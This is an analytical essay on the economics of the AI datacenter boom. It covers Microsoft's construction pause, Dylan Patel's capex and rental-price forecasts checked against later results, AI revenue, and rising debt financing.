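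They estimated that Oracle's contracts with OpenAI would bring in $150 billion in gross profit over five years, or $30 billion a year. They said the same business would have raised Microsoft's annual gross profit of $194 billion by more than 18%, though $30 billion is about 15% of $194 billion. The profit also depends on OpenAI paying in full, which was far from certain. They acknowledged that Microsoft turned the business down partly by choice, since OpenAI would have made up close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, at lower returns than Microsoft's cloud business usually earned.

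Nadella defended that choice when Dylan Patel questioned him in Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI* (2025). He said he didn't want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company," because a customer as large as OpenAI would eventually run its own datacenters. He wanted capacity that could serve many models and customers, in more countries, partly because European rules limit where companies can process data. He also didn't want to build several gigawatts around one generation of Nvidia's chips when the next would need different power and cooling.

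Patel replied that Microsoft could have built the capacity anyway and used it for Azure, Microsoft 365 or GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028 and now expected about 9.5. Nadella answered that he might want the missing capacity in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, or might want it a year later with newer chips.

Nadella's point about chips is reasonable, but it is a better argument for delaying chip purchases than for stopping construction. Patel pointed out in 2024 that servers make up most of a cluster's cost, so a company unsure about demand can finish the building and wait to fill it. Microsoft instead froze construction, which costs less than the servers and takes longest to restart. The risk of finishing a building early is that new chips may need more cooling than it can provide, and Nadella did say that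 each generation would make the datacenter look very different.

Patel then asked how the pause fitted with Microsoft's recent deals to rent capacity from neoclouds, including Nebius, Lambda and Iris Energy. Nadella said it was fine to rent now that he could see the demand. Ontiveros and colleagues called this the worst option, because Microsoft had declined to build its own capacity and was now paying the neoclouds' profit margin on computing it planned to resell.

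### Short of capacity

Bloomberg's *Microsoft CFO’s AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears* (2026) reported that Hood had "stomped the brakes" in late 2024. People working with her said that she had doubted the company's internal projections and worried that spending might get out of hand. This fits TD Cowen's interpretation better than Nadella's account that Microsoft had only wanted to build differently. It also suggests that Microsoft paused more because Hood doubted its forecasts than because customers had already disappeared.

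Demand then grew faster than Microsoft could serve it. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Balance AI Opportunities With Fear of AI Bubble*, which summarized the Bloomberg report, the demand surprised the company, and it had restricted new cloud subscriptions in some locations. Its managers met every week to divide computing among its businesses, and it was buying other companies' datacenter projects and renting from CoreWeave and Nscale. Some of its rivals had slowed down when Microsoft did, for similar reasons.

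Microsoft was already leasing again, committing to nearly $50 billion of additional datacenter leases in a single quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos estimated in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (2026) that by August Microsoft had signed binding contracts for more than 10 gigawatts since January, worth about $300 billion. That total includes leases, neocloud deals, Microsoft's own construction and power contracts. It is twice the 5 gigawatts of pre-leases that Patel cited to calm the market in 2025, but his figure covered only leases.

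Most of the new capacity will arrive only in late 2027 and 2028. The 1.5 gigawatts that Microsoft froze in 2025 would have been available much sooner. Patel had estimated that a gigawatt rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the frozen capacity would have been worth $15 billion to $22 billion a year. Computing capacity available within months has since become far more expensive. Ontiveros and colleagues thought Microsoft might realistically rent 3 gigawatts from SpaceX at $50 billion per gigawatt per year. This is a very bold forecast, because the total of $150 billion a year is nearly as much as Microsoft's entire capex for 2026. They argued that Microsoft could earn twice the rent by selling answers from OpenAI's models, and that a 90-day cancellation clause would limit the risk.

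In October 2026 Hood was still telling analysts that demand exceeded supply. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Azure had grown 48% over the year. Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, this time because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

The pause now looks like a mistake, at least as a forecast of demand, though it may have helped Microsoft's finances a little. Hood expected Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive through the 2027 fiscal year, while Meta's had just turned negative. But the companies differ in too many other ways for this to be much evidence that the pause helped.

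OpenAI, whose departure had helped to explain the pause, also caused much of the shortage. In October 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which SemiAnalysis estimated at about 7 gigawatts, and this left Microsoft short of computing for its own products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Microsoft now depends heavily on both companies, although Nadella had wanted to avoid relying on a single AI company.

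## How have his forecasts held up?

Most of Patel's forecasts from late 2024 were about how much money companies would raise and spend, and most of those have come true or nearly so. He was less accurate about the market for renting chips. He made the first four forecasts below on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and the other four on BG2.

| When | What he said | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
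| October 2024 | OpenAI would raise $50-100 billion by early 2025 | It announced $40 billion in March 2025, to arrive in stages, and $110 billion in early 2026 | Right about the scale, a year early |
| October 2024 | xAI could easily raise over $30 billion | It raised about $36 billion from December 2024 to January 2026, including $5 billion of debt | Right |
| October 2024 | The largest cluster would reach 300,000-500,000 GPUs in 2025, equal to about a million H100s | xAI said it ended 2025 with the equivalent of over a million H100s at two sites | Right, by xAI's count |
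| October 2024 | A single site would reach 1 GW in 2026 | Elon Musk claimed this for xAI in January, when satellite images showed cooling for only about a third of that | Unsettled |
| December 2024 | Wall Street's capex estimates were far too low | Capex at the four biggest spenders rose from $250 billion in 2024 to about $410 billion in 2025 | Right |
| December 2024 | Meta and Microsoft might let free cash flow fall close to zero | Meta's was negative in the third quarter of 2026, but Microsoft's held up | Half right |
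| December 2024 | Of 80 neoclouds, five to ten would survive | No shakeout on that scale by late 2026 | Wrong so far |
| December 2024 | 2026 would be the "reckoning", with a "clearing event" if models stopped improving | Models kept improving | Untested |

The OpenAI forecast mattered because Patel had said the company couldn't pay for the clusters planned for 2025 without that money. OpenAI got less than he expected, but construction went ahead because Oracle and others paid first. Investors then began to doubt that OpenAI could repay Oracle and the others. In March 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel said that shares in Oracle and CoreWeave had fallen sharply because of these doubts, and that for about four months suppliers had refused to sign deals with OpenAI. The suppliers changed their minds once OpenAI had raised the $110 billion.

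### Capex and cash

Wall Street did underestimate capex. In early 2025, analysts expected Alphabet to spend less than $60 billion that year, and it spent $91.4 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts 2026 guidance from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Even SemiAnalysis was too cautious about 2026. Early that year, it forecast that the same four companies would spend $600 billion.

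Patel said on BG2 that he based this forecast on SemiAnalysis's datacenter tracking, estimating what companies would spend to fill their new buildings with chips. That is a good way to forecast spending a year or two ahead. But somebody who thought AI was a bubble could have made the same forecast, because spending rises in a bubble too.

Some of this year's spending also won't earn anything for years. Patel said in March that a big chunk of Google's 2026 capex was going on deposits for turbines it would need in 2028 and 2029, construction for 2027 and down payments on power. This supports his case that revenue should lag behind spending, but it weakens his 2024 argument that companies could limit their losses by stopping partway. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its capex for the year, plus $152 billion of obligations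 that included leases yet to start.

Patel was right about free cash flow at one of the two companies he named. In the third quarter of 2026, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Microsoft, the other company he had named, reported much more cash than analysts expected, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). Over the previous twelve months, the four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Gizmodo reported that the total was expected to turn negative by 2027.

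Patel made a more specific forecast in the spring of 2026, when he said on television that Google's free cash flow would be "basically zero next year." According to *Google’s free cash flow will hit zero next year from AI capex* (Phillips, 2026), he considered Google and Amazon the best allocators of capital in history and thought investors should trust their judgment, so he did not mean the forecast as a warning. The forecast was not bold, because Alphabet had already said it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, more than the $164.7 billion its operations had generated in 2025.

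Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative earlier than Patel forecast. It was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, the first negative quarter since the company went public in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google goes cash flow negative for the first time*. It fell further, to minus $9.1 billion, in the third quarter, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stockpiling its own AI chips (TPUs) to sell.

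Patel had also said he didn't think the market was ready, and he seems to have been right. Alphabet's shares fell 7% after the July results, which Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) took as a sign of growing doubt about AI spending. The company had bought back no shares for two quarters and was planning to sell $40 billion of new ones. All of this shows how strongly Google's managers believe in AI, but they could be wrong for the same reasons as everyone else.

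### What is an old H100 worth?

Rental prices are a better test of whether the spending will pay off, because a chip has to earn back its cost before it becomes obsolete. In December 2024, Patel said that H100 rents were "tanking". A customer could get one for a little over $2 an hour on a one- or two-year contract, about half the list price, and contracts of three to six months had become cheaper than the three- and four-year deals of the past. Cahn had expected rents to fall when new clouds competed to rent out the same chips.

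By March 2026, H100 rental prices had risen again. Patel had seen AI labs sign two- and three-year contracts for the chips at up to $2.40 an hour, even though they were a couple of years old. He estimated that buying and running an H100 cost $1.40 an hour over five years.

The investor Michael Burry had argued that AI chips last three years or less, so companies that depreciate them over longer periods overstate their profits. Google, for example, generally uses six years for servers. Patel took the argument seriously. Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by much less. He said that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

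The prices below are Patel's, but the five-year comparison is only an illustration.

| Year of the chip's life | Hourly rent if new chips are plentiful | Hourly rent if they stay scarce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| 4 and 5 | $0.70 | $2.40 |
| Average | $1.28 | $2.24 |
| Average after costs of $1.40 | -$0.12 | $0.84 |

So the same chip either loses a little money or makes a lot, depending on what happens after its second year.

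Patel attributed the higher prices to a shortage of new chips, which makes what an H100 can earn matter more than how it compares with the latest chips. An H100 can also earn more than it used to because the software has improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 can produce more text with it, and that text is worth more. He thought the potential market for GPT-5.4's output was probably over $100 billion, compared with a few billion or perhaps tens of billions for GPT-4's.

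This is fairly strong evidence against a three-year life, at least for chips bought in 2023 and 2024. But the $2.40 was the top of the range, and Patel didn't say which labs had paid it. Many owners also can't charge the new price. He said that more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing was on contracts of over three years, so customers who signed early benefit from the higher prices. The left-hand column of the table could still come true later if chipmakers catch up with demand. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) also focused on the point when scarcity turns to surplus.

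Patel's worst forecast was that most neoclouds would fail, partly because rents were falling. It probably went wrong because rents then recovered. Some of the 80 may have closed quietly, but in August 2026 he said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that making money from rented computing was "not that hard". A company could install a rack of Nvidia's chips, download a free Chinese model and sell its answers for more than the computing cost. This forecast was too pessimistic, which is some evidence that he wasn't simply promoting the boom.

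### Revenue against the $600 billion

AI companies now have far more revenue than when Cahn asked where it was. Patel said in July 2026 that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $50 billion and that its free cash flow had turned positive in the second quarter, according to Wallstreetcn. OpenAI said its run-rate revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. Patel said that revenue had grown quickly since, thanks to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and in August he thought the company might start making a profit in the third quarter.

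Microsoft put its AI revenue run-rate at $13 billion in January 2025, and it is surely much higher now. But adding it to OpenAI's and Anthropic's would count some money twice, because both companies pay Microsoft for computing out of their own revenue.

Even without Microsoft, that makes at least $70 billion a year, about 20 times the $3.4 billion OpenAI was taking in when Cahn wrote in June 2024. Capex at the four big companies has roughly tripled since then. Spread over five years, Cahn's $600 billion comes to $120 billion a year. Two companies that sold very little in 2024 now take in more than half of that, not counting whatever AI adds to advertising at Google and Meta.

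However, some of that revenue comes from chips outside Cahn's calculation. Patel said in August that companies had installed a huge share of the world's computing in 2026 alone. Cahn's 2026 figure of $1.5 trillion is $300 billion a year over five years. Those chips and the 2024 batch together would have to bring in $420 billion a year, not counting chips bought in 2025. The newest chips have barely been used, so this isn't a fair test of them yet. But the gap in dollars is much larger than it was in 2024, even though revenue has grown faster than spending.

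Patel doesn't dispute this. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue in 2027, against about $2 trillion of capex across the whole supply chain, and he called the gap a "big mismatch." His more encouraging evidence was about individual datacenters. Renting a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and he said Anthropic had made as much as $50 million a year from a megawatt. It could spend the difference on training its next model.

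That comparison covers only the computing Anthropic uses to serve customers, not training, which is also expensive. The margin also depends on staying ahead of free models. In August Patel complained that the labs were holding back their best work for safety reasons, citing OpenAI's decision not to release a model called Astra. He said revenue per megawatt could stall or start to fall if this continued. OpenAI released a version of Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

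He also had an example from his own firm, SemiAnalysis, which has about 90 people. In November 2025 it was spending on AI at a rate of less than $100,000 a year. By the following July the rate was $11 million, or over $120,000 a year per person, and AI made up more than a third of the firm's combined spending on staff and AI. Few companies are likely to be this keen on AI, but this is real spending by a customer that could have stopped at any time.

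### Idle chips, debt and falling shares

Ed Zitron argued in 2026 that many of the chips Nvidia sells earn nothing because they are sitting in warehouses. If so, Nvidia's sales would be a poor measure of how much computing customers are using. He also published a two-part guide to AI debt and, in November, *The NVIDIA Bubble*.

Some evidence supports this. In November 2025 Nadella said that Microsoft could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, because it lacked finished buildings with power. Patel said in March that datacenter delays had affected Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. But buyers don't have to take chips they can't install. In December 2024 Patel expected Google to slow its TPU purchases for about six months because it had nowhere to put them.

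SemiAnalysis answered the reports of delays by pointing to its steady forecast for the hyperscalers' own construction. That forecast doesn't cover the smaller builders, which are probably more likely to run late, or show how many chips don't yet have a building to go in.

Zitron could be right about the warehouses even if there is enough demand. Customers can't use a chip that has no power supply, so warehouses could be filling up while rents for working chips rise. The owner still loses money, because the chip ages in storage, and six months is a tenth of a five-year life.

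Debt is a bigger problem for Patel's case. His 2024 remark that AI was "not debt financed yet" is much less true now. Epoch AI described a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, is supporting $30 billion of the debt, and this lowered the interest rate. The lenders accepted the remaining $4.5 billion without that support, so they evidently have some confidence in Anthropic, but most of the loan depends on a supplier's support for its customer.

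Nvidia has been doing similar things. In an early 2026 interview with Matt Turck, *NVIDIA's New Moat & Why China is Semiconductor Pilled*, Patel said Nvidia's $2 billion investment in CoreWeave mattered less than its promise to help secure and guarantee land, power and buildings. He thought Nvidia was responding to Google, which had been making such guarantees for companies that would install TPUs.

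Builders without a larger company's backing, such as Broadcom's for the Anthropic deal, pay much more to borrow. According to Li, Patel said at a conference in October 2026 that companies other than hyperscalers were taking on nearly half of the construction, usually without the finances to support it. Unsecured bonds from CoreWeave and similar companies were yielding close to 15%. A gigawatt now costs over $60 billion to build, up from about $40 billion in 2024. If a company borrowed all of that at 15%, interest alone would take $9 billion of the $10 billion to $15 billion it earned in rent each year, leaving very little to repay the loan. Patel also said that projects without a long-term purchase commitment from a hyperscaler found it very hard to get financing.

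Patel had forecast a "reckoning" for 2026. On BG2 he said the boom would depend on whether models kept improving, whether the hyperscalers would accept free cash flow near zero, and whether a lot of new capital would arrive. The models improved, most of the hyperscalers accepted the lower cash flow, and the capital came. That capital now costs much more, and by October Patel was naming finance as one of the main limits on construction, along with shortages of memory and other components.

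Shareholders had become nervous too. Alphabet's fall in July was one sign, and another came in October, when Amazon predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald noted that Amazon's results still disappointed Wall Street.

Falling share prices may mean that investors had overpaid for these companies, which is one meaning of "bubble." They don't show that datacenters are empty or that chips won't earn back their cost, and Patel's 2024 forecasts weren't about share prices. Lower prices could still affect construction, because companies that are running out of cash now want to sell shares to pay for it. The lower the share price, the larger the stake they must sell to fund each datacenter.
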